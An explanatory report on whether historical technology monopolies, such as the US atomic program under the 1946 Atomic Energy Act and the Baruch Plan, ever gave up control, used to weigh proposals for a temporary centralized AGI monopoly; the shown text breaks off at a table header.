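# Whether centralized technology monopolies have ever relinquished control

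## What would count as giving up control, and why does it matter for AGI?

A technology monopoly exists when one government, company or international body controls an important technology and others are either unable or forbidden to build a rival version. Some of these monopolies have ended or loosened. Four American or American-led cases are well documented: the transfer of the US atomic program to a civilian commission in 1947, the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, the satellite organisation Intelsat's loss of its monopoly, and the opening of GPS to civilian users.

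Some current plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would deliberately create a temporary monopoly, on the promise that its holder will later hand power back. Whether to believe that promise depends partly on whether the holders of earlier monopolies ever gave up control, and on what that involved in practice.

AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as skilled people. A centralized AGI project is a single national, international or corporate effort that is the only one legally allowed, or the only one able, to build the most advanced AI. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, describes a legal restriction in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), under which member countries would forbid the most advanced training runs anywhere outside a joint project. *Domestic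 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a restriction on supply, under which chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. Private developers could still legally do large training runs, but by the paper's own account the field would shrink "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

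*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines the consequences of a purely American version, in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. The government might not need to nationalise any company. The Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and, if read literally, could allow it to claim most of the necessary computing power, though whether this is feasible is debatable. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralize, but in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

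No such project exists in December 2026, and several companies compete at the frontier. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) describes a market that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI dominated until recently, and Pejic expects it to narrow to Anthropic and Google. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. These pledges do not merge the companies.

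### Five powers over a technology

Control over a technology consists of five powers: owning it, physically holding it, deciding how it is used, choosing who has access, and stopping others from building it. Property lawyers similarly treat ownership as a bundle of rights that several people can divide.

Suppose a village's only well is on a farmer's land. The farmer holds the deed, keeps the key to the gate, decides whether the water goes to kitchens or fields, chooses who may draw it, and has persuaded the council to forbid anyone else from digging. If the farmer unlocks the gate and lets the whole village draw water for free, life there changes a good deal. But the farmer has given up only one of these five powers, the choice of who may draw water, and can take it back by locking the gate.

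Holding an AI model mostly means holding its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computers can copy and run. Owning a model means holding the intellectual property in it. Access usually means permission to send the model requests over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's machines, so a developer can serve a billion people and still cut off any of them. Stopping rivals means controlling chips or having a government cap the size of their training runs.

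Relinquishing control means losing or giving up at least one of the five powers in a way the holder cannot easily reverse. What counts as easy is a matter of judgement. A legislature can repeal a law, but doing so takes votes and time, and a law is much harder to repeal if that requires a two-thirds majority rather than a signature. Released model weights are the extreme case, because nobody can recall them once thousands of strangers have downloaded them.

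### Four outcomes that look alike

People use "giving up control" for at least four different outcomes.

| Outcome | In the village | In an AGI project | What the old holder may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing control to another body | The farmer sells the well to a neighbour | A company passes its weights to a government | Possibly nothing, but the monopoly survives under a new holder |
| Sharing decisions | A committee sets the water ration | Several governments vote on when to release a model | The deed, the key and the ban on digging |
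| Opening access | The farmer unlocks the gate | The project sells use of its models to anyone | Everything except the choice of users, and often that too |
| Losing exclusivity | Someone else digs a well | A rival trains an equally capable model | Full control of the original |

Strictly speaking, a monopoly ends only when its holder loses exclusivity, which is also the only outcome that can happen without the holder's consent. Transferring the monopoly to a new holder can leave outsiders in the same position as before. Sharing decisions limits the holder only to the extent that the other decision-makers can enforce a vote the holder dislikes, so it matters who controls access to the technology.

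The same confusion affects calls to "democratise" AI. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that people use the phrase for four separate aims: sharing AI's use, development, profits or governance. They warn against treating wider access as if it achieved all four. A project could offer cheap AI to every country and still make every important decision alone.

Even careful writers conflate ending a monopoly with transferring it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives two examples of how a dominant project might return power, which are publishing its models openly and giving the weights to political leaders. Publishing the models puts copies in everyone's hands permanently, but giving the weights to political leaders only transfers the monopoly, and a head of government with an army may be harder to check than the engineers who had the weights before.

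### The case for a temporary monopoly

MacAskill wants an international project to have "at least a short-term monopoly" on AGI, mainly because this would give it time. He takes seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and capabilities climb very fast. Unlike a developer with rivals close behind, a monopolist could pause during that period, and MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time might be hugely valuable. A monopolist could also push ahead with the less dangerous uses of AI, ban some of the worst ones outright, and protect the weights from theft more easily.

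Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes the problem that a unified project is supposed to solve. Each company wants, or says it wants, to go slower and spend more on safety, but believes a competitor would overtake it if it did. In a single project, the companies could choose a pace together.

How much time this gains depends on who stays outside. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so merging the American companies would remove domestic rivals but still leave Chinese competitors. MacAskill proposes widening the lead with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He also wants several democratic governments in charge, so that no single country controls the resulting systems. He holds all of these views tentatively, and his main hesitations include bureaucracy and the concentration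 of power.

### The case against

An earlier paper from the same organisation, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), reached a different best guess. It compares one Western project with several and judges centralization "probably net bad", with a great deal of uncertainty, because it would concentrate power. With several projects, experts at one have the skill to spot misconduct at another and a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell good AI to many customers at low prices. And since a government's attention is limited, a single project would probably grow much closer to it than any one of five would, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

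A single project could have rules to make up for all this, such as an obligation to sell access, limits on lobbying, and outside scrutiny. But a company that competes for customers sells access because it would fail otherwise, while a monopolist does so because a policy requires it, and a policy is easier to abandon. Forethought's researchers had seen no plan that came close to explaining what would concretely stop the project from ignoring the checks on it once it was powerful enough to do so.

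They also doubt the benefits. China might respond to a merger by speeding up its own AI development. The weights would be harder to steal, but thieves would have more reason to try. Regulators could slow a race between companies without merging them, and the US government could help protect several projects, not just one. That last point weakens the security argument for centralizing. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that keeping weights from well-resourced states may be impossible without government assistance. This finding supports government help but does not show that there must be only one project.

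Whether concentrated power is worth accepting depends largely on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. The 2024 note puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, below 10 percent, which is lower than many of its writers' colleagues estimate. Someone who put it at 50 percent would value a pause far more and might accept a good deal of concentrated power to get one. The note lists other findings that would change its conclusion, including evidence that regulation cannot restrain the race, or a convincing design for a single project that stays within its limits.

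The argument is blunter outside research circles. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology with oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats calls for government control as the usual reaction to every new communications technology.

### Why the promise is hard to believe

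MacAskill's position and the 2024 note are closer than their headline verdicts suggest. A monopoly that reliably ended on time would meet much of the objection, since the worst fear is that its power becomes permanent. So the dispute comes down to whether a project can bind itself to give up its monopoly on schedule.

This is a commitment problem, meaning that a promise is hard to believe when whoever makes it will later be able to break it and gain by doing so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out is either impossible or brings a loss. If backing out is possible, the promise holds only if the loss from breaking it exceeds the gain when the promise comes due, however large the loss would have been when the promise was made.

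AGI could change both sides of that calculation. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a related promise, an American pledge not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They worry about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals together. The gains from breaking a promise would then be enormous, and penalties that look heavy today might look trivial. An ambitious government would therefore have every reason to sign, behave well and wait, so its good behaviour beforehand would reveal little about its intentions. Patell and Guest add that intentions change, because officials leave office and those who stay may want different things once dominance is within reach. Both problems also apply to a promise to hand power back.

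The lead that gives a project with a temporary monopoly room to pause also frees it from outside pressure, and a wider lead increases both effects. *AGI and World Government* acknowledges that if the intelligence explosion is large enough, returning power would be "the project's choice".

An AGI project may never gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that one is technically possible. If rivals expect to catch up within a few years, they still have some bargaining power. A smaller and shorter lead would make an AGI project more like past monopolies.

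Planners usually respond by setting the terms for ending an arrangement when they create it. An exit condition is a stated event or test that obliges the holder to give up some power once it is met, such as agreement among experts that AI systems are safe to develop further. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. An interim arrangement is a temporary agreement that obliges its members to negotiate a permanent one by a certain time. Intelsat began under interim agreements in 1964, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes, and MacAskill's draft treaty borrows the device. A project has reason to settle such terms early because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, some solutions are available only while nobody knows who will come out on top. A government that might lose has much more reason to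 insist on strict exit terms than one that knows it has won.

### Four questions for any case

A claim that some monopoly gave up control raises four questions.

1. What passed? The answer should name the powers that moved, out of the five, and the ones that stayed.
2. To whom? A civilian agency of the same government, a board of foreign partners, private shareholders and the general public are very different recipients.
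3. What pushed the holder? It may have been a law, a rival, a bill that somebody else offered to pay, or plain self-interest. Pressure from outsiders works only while outsiders have leverage.
4. Could it be taken back? If so, by whom, how quickly, and at what cost?

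## Did civilian control of the atomic program loosen the government's monopoly?

At the start of 1947, the US Army handed over the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that had built the first atomic bombs, to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Army lost the project's factories, laboratories and bombs, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, had fought the terms for months. But the technology stayed within the same government, and the law behind the transfer also made it a crime for anyone else in the country to start a rival program. The transfer is therefore a weaker example of a powerful institution parting with a technology than it first appears.

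### The fight of 1945 and 1946

In May 1945, three months before Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up a committee to advise President Truman on the bomb. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the committee's members were already drafting a law that would let the military keep shaping atomic research with little outside oversight. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill that October, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

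The May-Johnson bill would also have created a commission, with sole custody of raw materials, plants, technical information and patents. Both camps therefore accepted the government's monopoly but disagreed about who would run it. The bill would have set up a part-time board with a full-time administrator and deputy, and serving military officers could have filled any of these posts.

May allowed a single day of hearings. Groves and two leading wartime science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, testified that only government control could prevent misuse. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, three of the project's best-known physicists, found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and Oak Ridge complained that the commission and its administrator would answer to nobody,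 because they could use their own security rules to hide whatever they did. The scientists also expected the restrictions to keep young scientists out of the field.

Leo Szilard and other physicists went to Washington to lobby. The scientists founded a federation with one small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade union federation were among the groups that backed their cause. May conceded a second day of hearings. Truman then withdrew his support for May's bill, after an aide advised him that a good bill would have to draw on scientific expertise.

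Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a replacement bill on 20 December 1945. It put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge. Groves disliked nearly all of it, especially the rule that civilians would keep the weapons. He also objected to the weak security provisions, the small military role, and the full-time posts, because he thought part-time ones would attract more eminent people.

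Groves regained some military influence over the program. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016), he persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a body through which the armed forces could follow the Commission's work. This became the Military Liaison Committee. The Commission had to consult the Committee on any matter the Committee considered military. The Committee had no veto, but it could take a complaint to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, who could take it to the President.

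Congress also tightened secrecy. *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history by the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, reports that McMahon's first draft had a section allowing anyone to freely share basic scientific information, but that the final law did not. The history attributes the change to growing suspicion of the Soviet Union. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946, the House followed on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

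The National WWII Museum concludes that the scientists succeeded in their broader mission and that restrictions on sharing knowledge relaxed. The scientists did get civilians in charge, but the claim about restrictions is hard to reconcile with the statute. By the museum's own account, a scientist who shared atomic information under the May-Johnson bill would have risked a fine of up to $100,000 or up to five years in prison, whereas the law that passed carried the death penalty for the worst offences. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in the online archive The President and the Bomb, seems more accurate in judging that late changes thwarted some of the scientists' goals.

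### What Congress wrote into the Act

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* covered all five powers over the technology and gave nearly all of them to the Commission or the President.

The Commission became the exclusive owner of every American plant that could make enough fissionable material, meaning plutonium or enriched uranium, for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also owned all such material within American jurisdiction, whether existing or produced later, with compensation for anyone who lost it. A hospital or university could borrow some for treatment or research, but could never hold title to it or receive enough for a weapon, and had to return it if it broke the safety rules. Even uranium ore, once mined, could not change hands without a licence.

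The Act barred any "person" from producing fissionable material, owning a production plant or making an atomic weapon unless the Act authorized it. It also barred Americans from helping to produce fissionable material abroad. "Person" included every federal agency except the Commission, so these bans applied to the Army as well as to companies such as General Electric. A violation could bring five years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if the offender intended to injure the United States and a jury recommended it.

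Because a patent gives an inventor a private monopoly that might compete with the government's, Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and paid the owners of existing patents. Anyone who made such an invention had to report it to the Commission, generally within sixty days. Owners kept their patents on peaceful inventions, but the Commission could use those inventions and let its licensees use them in return for a reasonable royalty.

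The law limited access to knowledge through a new category, "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such data was secret by default and stayed restricted until the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Disclosing it could be a crime even for someone who had obtained it lawfully. Disclosure with intent to help a foreign nation could bring twenty years in prison, and disclosure with only reason to believe that it would help one could bring ten. If the person intended to injure the United States, the sentence could again be life imprisonment or death.

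Private companies could apply for licences to use atomic energy, but the Commission first had to report to the President on the proposed kind of use, and Congress then had ninety days to consider it. The Commission could revoke a licence at any time. It also had to refuse any licence that might foster a monopoly in the industry, even though it held a far larger monopoly itself.

The President kept the decisions about weapons. The Commission could make bombs only with his express consent, renewed at least once a year, and he set the yearly output of fissionable material. The Act did not specify who could order a bomb dropped. The President also appointed the commissioners, subject to the Senate's approval, and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress created a joint committee of eighteen members, which the Commission had to keep fully informed.

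One sentence in the section on military applications turned out to matter more than most of the rest. It let the President direct the Commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons or material to the armed forces, in whatever quantity he thought national defence required, and let him authorise the forces to make their own. Neither step required a vote in Congress, a declared emergency or the Commission's agreement.

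Two provisions of the Act allowed for the monopoly to loosen later. One let any later treaty approved by the Senate, or agreement approved by Congress, override conflicting parts of the Act. This left room for the international control plan that American diplomats were then presenting at the United Nations. The other banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective and enforceable international safeguards existed. This exit condition was weak because it had no deadline and the government that benefited from the monopoly would judge whether it had been met.

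### The handover

Truman ordered the transfer to take effect at midnight on 31 December 1946. His *Executive Order 9816*, which the Truman Library reproduces, covered all fissionable material, all atomic weapons and their parts, and the plants, patents, contracts and technical records. The Secretary of War could ask to keep particular items, and the President would decide if the Commission objected.

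*Report to the Congress by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Lilienthal, Bacher and colleagues, 1947) describes what the first commissioners had just taken over. The Manhattan Project employed more than 5,000 people directly, and its contractors had more than 50,000 others working on it. The biggest sites were Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium on a reservation of nearly 400,000 acres; Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where factories enriched uranium on 59,000 acres; and Los Alamos in New Mexico, where staff designed the weapons on 45,000 acres. The project also had laboratories in Chicago and Berkeley, and three more research sites were under construction. It had cost about $2 billion since the start of the war, although that figure is only a rough guide to its worth.

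In April 1947 the United States had only about thirteen atomic bombs, none of them assembled. When David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, briefed Truman that month, the written report left the number blank and Truman heard it aloud.

Daily work barely changed. General Electric still ran Hanford and the University of California still ran Los Alamos, under contracts that now belonged to the Commission. The Army's district engineer, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, became acting deputy general manager, and the Commission told him and everyone else to carry on as before. Groves agreed to stay on as a consultant. The commissioners kept the Army's security measures in full force.

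The move to civilian control expanded the government's monopoly. The Army had run the project on wartime authority, which Congress replaced with a peacetime statute that had no end date, gave the government ownership of fissionable material not yet made, and made rivals liable to imprisonment. Atomic Archive describes the Commission as taking over the "government monopoly" that its wartime predecessor had held. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes a commissioner who thought Congress had never created a peacetime agency with "such sweeping authority".

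### How the Act cut off Britain

Britain lost access to atomic information when the program moved to civilian control. It had been a partner in developing the bomb since the Quebec Agreement of 1943, and both Britain and Canada had contributed technology and staff. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the "substantial rift" that followed when the rules on restricted data stopped allies from receiving any information.

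The Act barred the Commission from distributing fissionable material to any foreign government, licensing one to use atomic energy, or exchanging information with one on industrial uses. An official who passed on weapons data to benefit a foreign nation faced prison. The Act made an exception for international arrangements, but it covered only treaties approved by the Senate and agreements that Congress approved after the Act. The exception did not help Britain, because Roosevelt and Churchill had made the Quebec Agreement between themselves, without either form of approval.

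Britain had been given access but controlled nothing it could withhold in return, and an agreement between two leaders did not bind Congress when it later wrote the rules. This is probably the most useful lesson for a junior partner in any joint technology project. The British built their own bomb and tested it in October 1952. They might have done so anyway, but after 1946 they had little alternative if they wanted a bomb.

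Congress again allowed limited sharing in October 1951, when *Public Law 235* (1951) amended the Act to let the Commission communicate certain restricted data to other nations, subject to a determination by the President. Congress did not declare that the international safeguards named in 1946 existed, so the exit condition played no part in the one loosening it might have triggered.

### The military's campaign to get the bombs back

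Inside the government, the armed forces began asking for custody of the weapons almost at once. The fullest account is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a classified study by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), which the government later released with many of its numbers blacked out. It comes from the side that wanted custody, but it presents both sides' arguments.

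The armed services argued that a fighting force must control its own weapons. They wanted a single chain of command from the President to the unit that would drop the bomb, because any break in it could cause confusion. They also said that crews needed to handle, assemble and repair the bombs before they could rely on them. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that civilian specialists who inspected them regularly would also find ways to improve them. Lilienthal held that only the President could change the arrangement. In June 1948 he conceded only that the Commission could not keep custody of weapons stationed at military bases overseas.

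Later that month the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany, but the atomic weapons stayed in the United States under civilian custody. On 21 July James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, formally asked Truman to give the stockpile to the armed forces. Truman refused, citing public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the general world situation. He told Forrestal privately that he might reconsider, perhaps after the autumn elections.

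Over the following two decades three presidents reversed the decision in stages.

| Date | The President's decision | What the Commission still held |
|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | Truman refuses to transfer the stockpile | Every weapon |
| Summer 1950 | Truman lets non-nuclear bomb parts go to Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier | All the nuclear components |
| April 1951 | Truman approves the first transfer of nuclear components, which go to Guam in June | Nearly all the nuclear components |
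| September 1952 | Truman accepts that the military should hold the weapons overseas, and as many at home as readiness requires | The rest of the stockpile |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower sends nuclear components to ships and to overseas sites under sole American control | Most of the nuclear components |
| August 1955 | Eisenhower approves wider dispersal, but keeps bombs above 600 kilotons under Commission custody | The largest bombs, even on military bases, and a reserve |
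| February 1959 | Eisenhower transfers the dispersed large bombs as well | A reserve of roughly 18 percent |
| February 1967 | Johnson transfers all remaining finished weapons | None |

Each transfer gave the military physical possession of weapons that a civilian agency had held. The Korean War prompted the first two, because bombs in New Mexico were of little use to squadrons overseas and the Air Force was short of transport planes. The size of the stockpile and the need for speed were the main reasons for later transfers. The stockpile grew from about thirteen weapons to some 12,300 by the middle of 1959, far more than a small civilian agency could look after at scattered bases. Missiles that stood ready with their warheads attached then cut the time for a decision from hours to minutes, and both the agency and the military concluded that it no longer made sense to collect weapons from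 a civilian custodian first.

By 1966 the Commission's share of the stockpile had shrunk to about 1,800 weapons, or 6 percent, which it kept at the military's own storage sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed transferring them to the military, which would abolish 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. The transfer settled a dispute that had once divided the cabinet, though the two sides spent several months arguing about the wording of the letter to the President.

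### A real constraint, or a change of office?

Those twenty years support two quite different readings.

Civilian control did check the military's access to atomic weapons. During the Berlin crisis, the military had bombers and trained crews, and its own Secretary urgently requested the bombs, but it did not get them. Until 1950 the armed forces held weapons only for short exercises. An officer who wanted to use one without authority would have needed civilians to release it first. *The President and the Bomb* attributes the arrangement to the Truman administration's fear of premature military use. *Guarding the guardians*, a study of how custody policy evolved, traces the origin of "assertive" civilian control to the 1946 Act. The check was also difficult to remove. The Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the matter repeatedly, and in 1952 the Pentagon dropped a plan to take over the whole stockpile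 after consulting the State Department and the Commission.

The other reading is that the bombs moved between offices of one state, and that the President could move them back whenever he liked. Every transfer in the table relied on the sentence about delivering weapons "from time to time", or on the nearly identical one that replaced it in 1954. In April 1951 the Commission's second chairman, Gordon Dean, learned that the Joint Chiefs had asked for nuclear components and called the White House. Truman had already decided by the time he invited Dean over. In 1949 Lilienthal had seen no evidence that justified a large increase in the number of bombs, but the government went on to build thousands.

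The Commission also had less control over the weapons than the term "civilian custody" suggests. At one permanent storage site around 1950, it had eleven people and the military had about 500, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons. By 1951, at least one commissioner considered custody "an empty concept." From 1956, the Commission no longer posted civilians with the largest bombs on ships and bomber bases. It appointed the commanding officers as its custodians instead, so a ship's captain held custody of the weapons on his own ship on the Commission's behalf.

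I would be a mistake to dismiss the check altogether on this evidence.

Civilian control mattered most between 1947 and 1950, when the stockpile was small, the bombs needed assembly by hand and the President wanted civilians to keep them. It weakened as each of those conditions changed, but the President kept authority over the use of the weapons. Even when the armed forces held almost every weapon, they could not fire one without his permission, given directly or delegated in advance.

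Whether civilian control loosened the monopoly depends on whether one counts the Army or the US government as its holder. The Army relinquished control, though unwillingly, when it lost ownership, possession and the right to build under a statute that it could not repeal. The armed forces took twenty years to recover full possession of the weapons and never recovered ownership of the factories. But the president could restore with a signature anything the US government had lost. The 1947 transfer also made it no easier for a foreign government, or an American company that wanted to build a reactor, to enter the field. Similarly, if an AGI project moved from a defence ministry to a civilian board, much would depend on whether the head of government could order the weights returned without anyone else's approval.

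### What private companies gained

The United States lost its monopoly on the bomb on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one of its own. The test first led to domestic pressure for more weapons, but it also reduced the value of keeping civilian nuclear technology secret.

The 1946 Act had made private nuclear power practically impossible, because no licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product, and an ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs. In *Public Law 703* (1954), the U.S. Congress replaced the Act with one that let companies own and operate reactors under licence. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History attributes the timing to the Soviet and British bombs, which had lessened the need for absolute secrecy, and to President Eisenhower's campaign to spread peaceful uses of atomic energy. Companies also gained a share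 in deciding how to use the technology, but the Commission kept title to the fuel and could revoke a licence. Investors still hesitated, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to limit what the industry would owe after an accident.

Congress also let companies own nuclear fuel from 26 August 1964. Until then they had leased it from the government, which suited an experimental industry better than a commercial one. According to the statutory notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, one section ended the automatic federal ownership established by the earlier law, and another left the government's powers of control and regulation unchanged. A utility could now own enriched uranium outright but still needed permission to possess it, so it gained very little control along with ownership.

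In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission. The agency had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, which had proved difficult and often controversial. Congress gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most of the rest, including the weapons work, to an energy research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The government kept all five powers, but the office that licensed private reactors no longer had to promote them.

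Enrichment, the process that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material, stayed in government hands the longest. Congress moved the commercial business into a government corporation in the early 1990s, and in July 1998 the government sold that corporation to private investors for about $1.9 billion. By then the business no longer had a monopoly abroad, because European and Russian suppliers were competing for the same customers. The buyers got the contracts and the right to run the two enrichment plants, but the Department of Energy kept ownership of the plants and leased them to the company. The company stopped enriching uranium at the last plant in 2013 and returned it to the department the following year.

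## Was the Baruch Plan a real offer to give up the bomb?

While Congress was writing the 1946 Act that kept atomic energy under government control, American diplomats at the United Nations were proposing to transfer the technology to an international authority. On paper, this went much further than moving the program from the Army to a civilian commission. The United States would have handed over its production plants, its bombs and finally its knowledge of how to build them.

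The Baruch Plan was never carried out. Some of the people who drafted the offer were plainly sincere, but the American government never set a date to stop making bombs, and by the autumn of 1946 neither side had much hope of an agreement.

### An authority that would own the mines

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons, and called for a UN commission to bring atomic energy under control. The Soviet Union joined the call in December, and the UN General Assembly created the twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. The founding resolution required the commission to work in separate stages, each of which had to build confidence before the next began. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reports that the Soviets accepted this wording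 mainly because Western governments agreed in return to tie the commission closely to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The stages and the veto later became the two disputes that were hardest to settle in the talks.

The Americans had promised international control of atomic energy before anyone had worked out what it would involve. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee on the question, whose members included Groves, Bush and Conant. The committee gave the work to five consultants: Lilienthal, Oppenheimer and three company executives. They worked on it almost full time for seven weeks and toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out the plan in March 1946.

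The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that a ban on bombs backed only by inspectors would fail. If countries could enrich uranium only for reactor fuel, an inspector who found an enrichment plant would have to judge what its owners intended. If only an international body could run such plants, the existence of any other plant would itself be a violation.

The consultants therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, and the plants that made fissionable material. The Authority would also do its own research on explosives so that its staff would recognise a secret weapons program. Countries could still run laboratories and power reactors under licence, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured", meaning mixed with another isotope to make it useless in a bomb. Soon after the report came out, Groves and several scientists correctly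 attacked denaturing as impractical. The consultants had admitted that a sufficiently skilled country could remove the added isotope.

The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse by spreading its plants across several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, others would have plants too. This was one of the better ideas in the report, because it did not depend on anyone's good faith. But at the start every working plant would still be in the United States, which would therefore have the advantage if the system broke down early. The consultants pointed this out to reassure Americans, though it could hardly have reassured anyone in Moscow.

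The report was vaguest about when the United States would give things up. According to Wu, the consultants had not wanted to discuss stages, because they thought a timetable would signal distrust of the Soviet Union. Acheson's committee insisted on including them. Bush argued that the United States had sent its armies home and the Soviet Union had not, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Groves wanted every step spelled out, to show where Americans would stand if somebody double-crossed them.

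The consultants gave in and added a section, but only in general terms. In his covering letter, Acheson accepted that the plan would require the United States to stop making bombs at some point, but he left the timing to the American government. Nobody settled what would happen to the existing bombs.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. In his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but added a good deal about punishment.

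The consultants had seen their plan as a warning system. If a country seized a plant or started its own, other countries would know early enough to react. Baruch thought a warning was not enough and wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as holding a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its staff. He worried that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. When he proposed this to Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups, they unanimously opposed it as unworkable.

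Baruch wanted penalties for violations, but the UN Charter let any of the five great powers veto a punishment, including its own. He sought to remove that veto for atomic violations only and, according to Atomic Archive, favoured a simple majority vote instead.

Baruch also set a firmer condition for American disarmament than anything in the consultants' March report. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once an adequate control system was in "effective operation" and the punishments were in place. But disarmament would come at the end of the process, and the words "adequate" and "effective" were open to dispute. In July, Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it.

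Accounts differ on how far Baruch's plan departed from the earlier one. A US Energy Department history, OSTI's *international control*, treats enforcement as his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period for lessons about AI, describe a more hawkish and more business-friendly plan. Baruch left much of the mining and refining to private companies, and he made a survey of uranium deposits one of the first steps, which would have exposed Soviet secrets early. They are right about the mines, but the early survey was not new, since the consultants had also called it an essential first step. The part of the American plan that probably troubled Moscow most was therefore already in the earlier version, which many people remember as the generous one.

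### Gromyko's answer and three years of stalemate

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Governments would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons, and then destroy all existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and see that governments kept the agreement, and the veto would apply throughout.

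Neither side changed its position much. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the American plan at the General Assembly as a device for preserving a monopoly, and warned that others might soon have atomic bombs too. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report went to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto could stop it, and in March 1947 the Council sent the problem back to the commission.

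The talks continued for more than two years after that. The commission's second report, in September 1947, contained 21 detailed proposals on inspections and surveys, including rules for search warrants. The Soviets would accept periodic inspections of declared plants but no resident inspectors, and they offered very little on finding undeclared plants. At one point the delegates could not agree on what it meant to "destroy" a bomb. The Americans argued that breaking up the mechanism achieved little unless somebody also controlled the nuclear fuel inside it, and the Soviets refused to discuss control separately from destruction. In May 1948 the commission admitted it had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

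The United States kept making bombs throughout this period. It had about 7 at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

### Who would have had to go first

Neither government published a full timetable. The table below reconstructs the American sequence of steps from Acheson's letter and Baruch's speech, and the Soviet sequence from Gromyko's proposal and the later debates.

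| Point reached | US has given up | US still holds | Soviet Union has given up | Soviet Union still holds |
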